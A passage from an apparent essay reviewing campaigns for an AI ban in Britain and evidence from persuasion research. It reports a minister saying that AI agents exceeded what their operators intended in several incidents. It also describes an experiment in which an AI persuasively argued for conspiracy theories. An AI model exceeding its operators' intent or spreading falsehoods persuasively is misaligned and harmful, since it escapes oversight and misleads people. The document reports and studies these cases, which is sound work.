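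Other commenters were more impressed. One thought the early signatures were the hardest to get, and that ControlAI might be only a factor of ten away from success. Another thought information might be enough for "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, but that legislators would have to accept the worldview behind a law that stops companies making a lot of money. Alfour asked for a definition of "real" that meant more than "difficult" or "not done yet". He wants a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. That is a sensible way to test the objection, provided the later steps require politicians to give something up.

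Since then several signatories have done more. On 19 November 2026 Lake led what *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described as the first debate on that subject in the main Commons chamber. Two other signatories, Lord Alton and Sir Desmond Swayne, took part in an AI inquiry by Parliament's human rights committee, which Alton chaired (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The committee later demanded a comprehensive AI bill, according to *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (The News International, 2026). Because the inquiry was about human rights, it is better evidence of these politicians' interest in AI than of their fear of extinction. The critic's guess now looks wrong about Lake and Sobel, but it may still be right about most of the others.

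### The House of Lords in January 2026

In the first of the two Lords debates, on 8 January, Lord Fairfax, a signatory, asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to seek an international agreement prohibiting it, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes parliamentary records. Answering a separate question on 26 January, ministers said that people still disagree about how to define superintelligence and whether it is achievable, as Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) shows.

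The debate on 29 January is a better test of Alfour's theory, because the peers who spoke were already well informed. Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support and asked what the government planned to do about an international moratorium. In Parallel Parliament's transcript, ten peers spoke besides the minister. Five favoured a moratorium or prohibition, and four of them were on ControlAI's list by May. The other five opposed a moratorium or doubted that it could work, and none of them was on the list. A signature therefore does seem to be some evidence of what a politician thinks.

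Most of the doubters did not dispute the danger. Baroness Neville-Jones entirely agreed it was real and called a moratorium "highly desirable", but thought the United States would obstruct one while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, considered a moratorium unenforceable and suggested giving the institute legal powers to test companies' models. Lord Patel thought moratoriums don't work and feared losing medical advances. Lord Markham accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10%, but concluded that Britain should not restrict itself. He argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme and that North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it first.

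Another briefing about extinction would not answer these objections. Markham was partly attacking a one-sided moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed, but his point about hidden projects applies to an international agreement too. A campaigner would need to persuade these peers that inspectors could find a secret project and that the US government might change its position. This looks like the hardest of the four steps.

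The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it. She praised the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and said she was "unable to speculate on any further legislation". The critic of Alfour's essay had not found the two debates very convincing as evidence, because the Lords has little power and discusses five to ten subjects every working day.

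### From the amendment to the Prime Minister's principles

On 18 March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs tabled Sobel's amendment to a government cyber security bill, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and required a report on what might cause one, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered it by early May, according to lgonza and the co-author. When a peer asked about AI legislation in July, the government pointed to its planned "regulation for growth" bill, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

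Sobel's bill of 8 September went much further and would have made developing superintelligence a crime. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency next year. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. This letter is better evidence for Alfour than the milder original statement, because its signatories backed an actual ban. At least four of them, John McDonnell, Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster and Lord Butler, had signed the original statement by May, which may have made it easier for them to sign the letter.

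The bill is unlikely to become law while the government opposes it, but politicians often introduce such bills mainly to raise awareness, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out. If Lake's debate on 19 November was the first on advanced AI in the Commons chamber, MPs can't have debated the bill on 13 November, when its second reading was due.

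Burnham changed the government's tone. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that humans must stay in control of AI, that developers should be open about risks and let independent experts check their work, and that AI should be used for good. These principles do not include a ban. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he reads from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He said his intervention came from the institute and from conversations with AI companies and other national leaders.

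That account supports the critic, who had defended the institute's work against Alfour. Politicians also had new reasons, unrelated to any campaign, to worry about AI. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended in several incidents over the summer (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). ControlAI's briefings may have prepared MPs to take those incidents seriously, but they might have done so anyway.

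ControlAI could test the effect of its briefings by choosing at random which politicians to approach first in a country where it is just starting. If those politicians raised superintelligence more often over the next six months than those it had not yet contacted, the briefings would be the likely reason.

### Which audience has already made up its mind

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, also recommends informing people rather than persuading them, but chooses a different audience. The post argues that machine learning researchers, American policymakers and people who argue about AI online had already heard the case and made up their minds, so further papers and demonstrations would hardly move them. It calls talking to lower-level politicians useless because the relevant parts of the US government answered to Elon Musk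 and J.D. Vance, who had settled views. It recommends turning to the general public, most of whom, according to the post, did not know that engineers don't write an AI system's behaviour line by line.

The author based this on research suggesting that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and on the first attempt. A failed attempt leaves the listener better informed and harder to persuade. With experts, the author expected better results from framing, which changes how much weight people give to their existing beliefs. For example, an advocate might present today's AI as a poor route to an ambitious future instead of asking for a pause.

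This conflicts with Alfour's view less than it seems to. A British backbencher who has never heard of superintelligence is closer to the post's general public than to its experts. But the post was too pessimistic about junior politicians. According to lgonza and the co-author, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in over 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. Experts could change their minds too. One commenter objected at the time that machine learning researchers constantly revise their views, and by September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were endorsing a slower pace.

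The public may also be harder to inform than the post assumed. Another commenter described workers whose bosses buy them a chatbot, raise their targets by 40% and blame them when it doesn't help. Many conclude that AI is a scam that companies use as an excuse for layoffs. An advocate who tells them that AI is improving quickly sounds like the boss. They already have an opinion about AI from experience, so the advocate has to change their minds before the warning makes sense.

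Public pressure is also a slow way to collect signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which won over an estimated five to ten parliamentarians. Direct briefings work much better, but ControlAI mainly briefs backbenchers and peers, while the government controls most of what becomes law in Britain. lgonza and the co-author found 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The Big Ask, which campaigned for a climate bill, faced a similar problem, but 200,000 people wrote letters in support. The government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began, and it became law in 2008.

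## How people change their minds

Neither Soares nor ControlAI ran an experiment that randomly assigned people to hear a blunt or a gentle message. Political scientists and psychologists have run such experiments on other subjects, including immigration, transgender rights and conspiracy theories. Advocates on both sides of the AI dispute cite this work, but they often treat a result about one kind of change as if it applied to every kind.

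*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* defines persuasion as an attempt to change beliefs, attitudes or behaviours. A campaign against superintelligence needs a slightly finer division:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A belief | A voter comes to think AI could cause human extinction. |
| A policy preference | She comes to favour a ban. |
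| How much she cares | She would change her vote over it. |
| What she does | She writes to her MP. |

People can change what they believe about AI, which policy they favour, how much they care about the issue or what they do about it, and any of these changes can happen without the others. Suppose a campaign convinces 100 people that AI could kill everyone, and 40 of them come to favour a ban, 10 care enough to vote on it and 2 write to their MP. A second campaign that finds 100 people who are already afraid and helps 5 of them write would produce more letters without changing anyone's beliefs.

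### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is a long doorstep conversation in which canvasser and voter exchange personal stories without judgement. An early study of it, published in *Science* in 2014, suggested that a short conversation could have a lasting effect on people's views of gay marriage, but the journal retracted it months later. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts that the first author had admitted falsifying details of the study. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had uncovered the problems while trying to repeat it.

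Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment with the same organisation, the Los Angeles LGBT Center, and a Florida group. *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) describes how canvassers in Miami knocked on doors after the county had passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The canvassers asked voters for their views and showed them a video with arguments from both sides. They then asked voters about a time when other people had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see how this was similar to what transgender people go through. The conversation took about ten minutes.

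The 1,825 people on the canvassers' lists had already completed an online survey that seemed unrelated to the visit. Half were assigned to this conversation and half to one about recycling, and 501 came to the door. People who answer the door to strangers may differ from people who don't, so the recycling conversation provided a comparison group who had also answered. The researchers sent follow-up surveys after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months.

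Voters who had discussed transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale. By comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The greater acceptance of transgender people lasted the full three months, among Republicans as well as Democrats.

Support for the law did not differ between the two groups in the first two surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many voters in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question. From then on the canvassed voters were more supportive, by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to +3 at six weeks and 0.30 at three months. The gap also persisted after an attack advertisement. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for warmth, because the researchers changed the question partway through (though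 they registered the plan first) and the three-month gap is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass. But the results do show that people can feel differently about a group and still not connect that feeling to a law.

The experiment couldn't show which part of the conversation had worked. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) later separated the parts in three experiments with 6,869 voters. In the first, some canvassers used only arguments about unauthorised immigrants, while others used the same arguments and also exchanged stories with voters without judging them. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, but adding the stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months.

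That effect was small, with a *d* of 0.08. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If answers on a 100-point thermometer had a standard deviation of 25 points, a *d* of 0.08 would be 2 points. The other two experiments, on attitudes toward transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and, for conversations by phone, 0.04. An advocate who cites only the 10 points from Miami therefore promises more than the larger studies found.

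Kalla and Broockman attribute the result to self-image. People dislike feeling manipulated or admitting that they were wrong, and they find a story harder to argue with than a claim. On this theory, condemnation makes things worse. Their example is Hillary Clinton calling many of Donald Trump's supporters a "basket of deplorables", which Trump's campaign then repeated in its own advertisements. But these experiments did not test that part of the theory, because no group of voters received a condemnation.

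### Does listening persuade?

Many people concluded from deep canvassing that you change someone's mind by listening to them. Erik Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Roni Porat tested this in *Listen for a change?*, and BFHU's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025) presents the result as a challenge to decades of advice. Trained canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers separately randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement.

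The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and both effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made participants think better of the canvasser and think harder about the conversation, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

This is strong evidence against the idea that good listening makes a message more convincing, but it doesn't show that rudeness is harmless. Experiments of this kind usually compare excellent listening with ordinary listening, so interrupting or mocking someone might still do damage. The canvassers also talked to each person only once. A campaigner who has to negotiate with the same engineer for five years has more reason to care what the engineer thinks of her.

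The most useful story may be one about the people the policy affects. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, compare several ways of using narratives and favour "perspective-getting", in which the listener hears about the experience of someone in the other group. Campaigners can't simply copy this, because nobody has lived through extinction. They could tell the story of a researcher who left an AI company, but these experiments didn't test stories about something that hasn't happened yet.

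### Why election campaigns rarely change votes

Ordinary political campaigning is much less persuasive. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 earlier field experiments and reported nine new ones. Its best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election.

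Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions to the average effect of zero, which PoliSciData summarises. Campaigns persuaded some voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. Campaigning long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect tended to fade. In one state, the union-affiliated group Working America ran early experiments to learn which voters would respond, then focused on them. Kalla and Broockman report that this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition.

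In these studies, voters choose between two candidates whose parties they all know. People have less to go on when they decide what to think about superintelligence, so a campaign may have more influence on them. The experiments also show that changing people's minds and getting them to act take different skills. Kalla and Broockman note that good personal conversations reliably increase turnout but seldom change people's views for long. Such conversations can therefore get people who already sympathise with a cause to vote.

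### Evidence that answers a person's own reasons

Conspiracy beliefs should be hard to change with evidence, because many psychologists think people hold them to meet a need for certainty or control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed because they used poor counter-evidence. For example, a general pamphlet about the moon landings won't address the specific photograph that convinced a particular believer.

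Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, along with their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then wrote back and forth for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against the theory using each participant's own reasons. The others talked with the AI about something unrelated, such as firefighters or whether they preferred cats or dogs.

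In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory with the AI than among the others. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The effect had not faded two months after the first study. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 as true.

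Those figures come from the original paper, which has since been corrected. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explained that Costello and colleagues had found inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows that a coding error had put into the public dataset. They released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 participants in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and belief still fell by about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reported that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan had also reproduced the result twice with his students.

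The effect is large for this field. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled 273 results from earlier experiments with 27,996 people, and Costello and colleagues report its average effect as 0.16, on a scale much like *d*. Their own two studies found effects of 1.15 and 0.79. Study design probably explains part of the gap, since much of the earlier work presented one fixed argument to people who might never have believed the theory.

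Several later experiments asked why the conversations work:

- Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an expert instead of an AI. It made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims by 5.
- *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people and found that the effect survived most of the changes.
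- Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, worked with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. One version of the AI tailored its arguments to their information and another to their values. Both reduced belief, with no significant difference between them, and the most convinced people moved furthest. Both also did better than a plain statement that the claim was incorrect.

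The last result is some evidence against the view that advocates must first translate everything into the listener's values. It is also some evidence against relying on slogans, since telling people that a claim was false had less effect than answering their reasons, and a slogan like "Ban AGI" contains no reasons.

One likely reason arguments worked here but failed on the doorstep is that the AI could answer whatever a participant had written, while the canvassers used much the same arguments with everyone. Another is that the two teams measured different things. Learning that a photograph has an innocent explanation removes a reason for a specific belief, but no single fact determines how a voter feels about immigrants. Beliefs and feelings can still change together. According to ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, fact-based conversations lowered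 belief in those theories and made people more favourable towards Jews.

Effects on action were less consistent. After the conversations in the 2024 study, participants were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of the theory, though few had wanted to protest to begin with. The study measured only stated intentions and did not track what participants later did.

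Ridicule, as well as a gentle tone, has worked against conspiracy theories. Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, gave 813 Hungarians a rational rebuttal, ridicule of people who believe such theories, or an appeal to empathise with the people the theories accuse. The rebuttal and the ridicule reduced belief, but the appeal to empathy did not. Geoffrey Miller might welcome the result for ridicule, but it comes from one online experiment with strangers and is weak evidence about whether an engineer will listen to someone who has called her evil.

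People can also be persuaded of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued against the theory with some people and for it with others, and shifted average belief substantially in both directions. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction could reverse the increase in belief. The AI's arguments against the theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while its arguments for the theory had little effect on them.

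Finding that a message persuades people doesn't show an advocate that it is true, or even honest. This applies equally to a frightening speech about extinction and a soothing one about innovation.

### The search for backfire

Cautious advocates often fear that a forceful argument will make a sceptic more sceptical. Psychologists call this a backfire effect. The idea comes largely from a 2010 paper by Nyhan and Reifler, in which conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe it.

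Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for more cases by testing corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They found no correction that reliably made people believe the false claim more strongly. Alexander Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, similarly reports that across many survey experiments, people on opposite sides of an issue who receive the same information both tend to move a little toward the position it supports, and by roughly the same amount. If support for a policy is 30% among Republicans and 70% among Democrats, a good argument might raise it to 33% and 73%. The gap between the parties would stay the same, so someone who looked only at the gap could think the argument had failed.

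Researchers still disagree about whether science is an exception. Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis of 75 studies concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science did not, on average, succeed. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) rejected that conclusion. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), by the original team, explains that their measure compares the effect of a correction with the influence the false claim still has afterwards.

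Suppose people who have never heard a myth rate it 20 out of 100, people who have heard it rate it 60, and people who then read a correction rate it 40. The correction removed 20 points and left 20, so on this measure the debunking effect is zero. If the correction had lowered belief only to 50, the effect would be negative, and the team's definition would call that backfiring even though belief fell by 10 points. Someone who reads that a correction "backfired" should check whether it made people more wrong or only partly corrected them.

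Corrections wear off more often than they backfire. Yonsei Comm SSK's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) describes two experiments with nearly 7,000 people in which the benefit of a fact-check was often temporary. The effects of the AI conversations lasted longer, perhaps because people had to think through their own reasons. But lasting change may not require tailored evidence. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* reports durable gains on a subject where party loyalty is strong.

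### Who polarised the climate debate?

Climate change is the usual example of strong evidence failing to persuade the public. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a post written during an earlier wave of alarm about chatbots, argues against trying to win over the public with forceful, detailed arguments. It says that as evidence and expert opinion on the climate converged, half the public became substantially more sceptical that humans were responsible, and it warns that the same may happen with AI.

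The post relies on *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, a 2013 paper by Deborah Lynn Guber about polarisation between the American parties. Republicans and Democrats did move apart, but that alone doesn't establish why. According to the post, the reasons are unclear, but backfire probably wasn't to blame, and people may have been rewarded socially for agreeing with those around them.

Experiments that show conservatives climate arguments mostly find the parallel movement Coppock describes, not the retreat we would expect if the arguments themselves had driven conservatives away. A better explanation has to include something that pushed the two parties in different directions at the same time, as party leaders did. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, was campaigning for a cap on carbon emissions, and Newt Gingrich appeared with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi in an advertisement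 calling for action. A year later only eight House Republicans voted for a cap-and-trade bill, and by the next presidential primaries Gingrich had disowned the advertisement. The scientific case had not weakened in that time. Kalla and Broockman treat it as well known that people adopt their preferred party's positions, and many Republican voters seem to have done so here.

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, 2012) tracked Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. The state of the economy and signals from politicians best explained the changes, while scientific information had little effect. However, politicians also respond to voters, so the influence could run both ways. The study also measured overall concern rather than the gap between parties, and some of that gap may exist because sceptics became Republicans,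 not because anyone changed their mind about the climate.

People also find it hard to separate an argument from the person making it. The best-known forceful case for climate action was *An Inconvenient Truth*, and its presenter, Al Gore, had been the Democratic candidate for president six years earlier. A Republican who watched it saw a lot of evidence, but also learned to associate that evidence with the Democrats. The post is therefore right that climate advocacy went wrong somewhere, but its explanation is probably mistaken. The history gives campaigners more reason to worry about who delivers a message than about how forceful it is.

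This matters for AI because the issue isn't firmly tied to either party. According to the post, views on AI did not yet follow tribal lines. Since then, Sanders has become the best-known sponsor of a ban in Congress, and Sacks, who served in Trump's administration, has become one of the most vocal opponents of a slowdown. If each party's voters learn about superintelligence mainly from these two men, the same argument could become polarising, though nobody can yet say that this has happened.

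### What this means for each approach

The research on backfire gives some support to advocates of a ban message. Researchers have struggled to show that plain evidence hardens people's opposition, so fear of that effect is a weak reason for an adviser to avoid mentioning extinction to a senator. The conversations about conspiracy theories also suggest that people with strong views will listen to specific evidence.

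But the evidence in those conversations was unusually good. An AI can show a believer that a document is fake or that a witness changed his story. The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone is a prediction that experts dispute, and no fact-checker could mark it true. Campaigners can offer solid evidence for parts of the case, such as that engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, but they have to argue for the rest. The studies give much less support to slogans without evidence. A slogan might still make people care more about something they already believe. *News That Matters* (1987), by Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder, found that viewers who saw extra television news stories about a problem came to rate it as more important. The other studies described here mostly measured beliefs and attitudes, so they don't show how a campaign could make AI the issue that decides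 someone's vote.

The evidence removes one of the most popular arguments for bridging, that listening opens people up to persuasion. Another argument still holds, because listening did make people think better of the person they were talking to. Bridging can also help both sides find out what they disagree about. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes two conversations about AI risk between its author and a friend who had worked at DeepMind. The first went badly. In the second, the author stayed calm and presented arguments gently, and they discovered that they differed mainly over timing. The friend thought dangerous AI was about 30 years away, if it ever came. The post doesn't report that he changed his mind, but they now had a specific question to argue about.

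Deep canvassing is a poor model for bridging, although its warm tone makes the two look alike. The canvasser wants to persuade someone of a view she already holds, and she doesn't set out to reconsider it herself. In a joint inquiry into AI risk, the campaigner has to be open to changing her own mind. None of these experiments measured whether the persuaders changed theirs.

The climate history supports recruiting messengers from both parties before either party's leaders take a position. This is part of bridging, but blunt campaigners can do it too. The *Statement on Superintelligence* did so while calling for a prohibition, with signatories from left and right. This research offers little support for Miller's proposal to shun developers, because nobody in these studies tried to shame people out of their jobs.

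## What has changed minds about AI risk

Few experiments have tested messages about AI itself. The best of them compare messages about different topics, such as extinction and job losses. They don't compare a call for a ban with an invitation to examine the risks together, so they can settle only part of the dispute.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested AI ethics researchers' complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news headlines with opening lines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing.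 The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on how people rated *present* harms was less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
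|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 result was clearly significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The −0.42 result, the only one that looks like distraction, narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The article's title is a little firmer than these numbers justify, but the results give the distraction theory hardly any support.

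In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but that the two would matter about equally if they happened. The second answer is odd if existential harm means the end of humanity, so some participants may not have been picturing that.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, points out that they do not show how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. These effects were a large part of what the ethics researchers resented. A foundation can't spend the same grant on two problems, even if readers can worry about both.

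### From worry to a petition

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tested which AI harms make people willing to act. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab planned to present different harms to different groups and record both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports the results from 3,467 British adults. On the Lab's index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when the harm was already happening and when they were concerned for others.

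This is the best evidence that extinction is a poor way to open a petition drive. But the score of 14 is an index value, not the percentage of people who acted, and the essay doesn't explain how the Lab calculated it. Suppose the index measured only signatures, and 30% of people signed after reading about the environment. If zero means that nobody signed, a score of 14 means about 4% did. If zero means that 23% signed, as they would have without reading anything, a score of 14 means 24% did. Talking about extinction would be disastrous for campaigners in the first case but only a modest handicap in the second.

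More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition, which makes this a better test than one that only asks about intentions. But the petition was for AI regulation, and someone who has just read that AI could kill everyone may want something stronger.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after Soares's public book event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

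About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed in the same range for 54.

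How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing. The groups started the evening with similar estimates, so already being near the top of the scale does not explain why the better-informed people kept theirs. They had probably heard most of the arguments before and decided how strong they were. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments, but only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, which could easily be chance.

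People also became more confident in their estimates, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Confidence rose most, by 0.80, among those with little prior familiarity. After an hour's discussion, these newcomers were both more worried and more certain. A campaigner may welcome this, but someone who wants open inquiry might have hoped that hearing two sides would leave at least some newcomers less sure.

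The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much estimates would have risen after an hour spent thinking about AI with a different speaker. Attendees who had just heard the speaker argue that everyone will die may also have felt some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if they included those who liked the talk least, the reported average rise is too high. The study's two authors were the speaker and the moderator.

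The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 57% of them put the risk at 40% or more before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. A talk that moves this audience might have no effect on sceptics, or it might have a larger one, since their estimates have more room to rise.

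The study also cannot separate the effect of the ban message from that of the bridging approach, because the evening included both. Soares's thesis was very blunt, but Kestin publicly put objections to him that he had collected beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The thesis itself may have changed people's minds, or they may have trusted it more because they saw it challenged. The organisers could have tested this by randomly assigning half the audience to a separate room where Soares gave an hour-long talk without the objections.

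The survey also had no question about a ban. Its only question about what to do used the Center for AI Safety's 2023 "global priority" statement. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. A listener could agree with that statement and still want a careful company to build AGI as soon as possible.

### Experts and short readings

We can't learn much about experts in general from the ten at Harvard. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academic researchers in machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Each then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

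Three of the texts were warnings: one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general; and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Experts who read the warnings became slightly more concerned, but none of the changes was statistically significant, and the contrasting texts produced similar responses. One reader objected to a text that extended a trend line into the future, saying that by the same logic he would be very rich from the stock market. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing.

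This fits the pattern at Harvard, where people who knew more changed their views less, and the advice to concentrate on newcomers. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and a sample that small would detect only a large effect. Spending five minutes with a text that can't reply, unlike the AI in the conspiracy theory studies, is also a weak test of whether experts can be persuaded.

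Field attributes the scepticism to ignorance of safety concepts. About 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek control. The experts least familiar with the concepts were also the least concerned. Learning the concepts may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to learn them. The reading experiment could have helped decide between these explanations, but its results give little support to Field's.

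### Three minutes, a doorstep and a chatbot

Some advocates have gathered evidence of their own, and their results are more encouraging, mostly because the tests were easier to pass.

For *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the survey, including the reading. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. A story about people gradually losing control of AI did best, but the differences between the texts could have been due to chance. The other three texts used expert opinion, an analogy about superintelligence, and an explanation of how AI might pursue its goals too literally.

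Wilson concludes that public concern is highly "tractable", which is too strong. The pilot had no comparison group, and Wilson did not measure participants' views before they read the texts. He asked them afterwards whether the text had changed their minds, when it was obviously meant to. The possible answers included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned". Twenty of the participants were friends and family. The pilot does show that few people resented the texts, since only 2% reported being less concerned.

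Alex Bores, who favours AI safety laws, was a congressional candidate in New York's 2026 Democratic primary. One of his volunteers, who had canvassed for about 160 hours across various campaigns, reported never having seen an issue catch on like AI. About 90% of the voters who talked to the volunteer had a full conversation about AI on the volunteer's terms. The volunteer urged others to talk about AI risk in that primary and in one in California.

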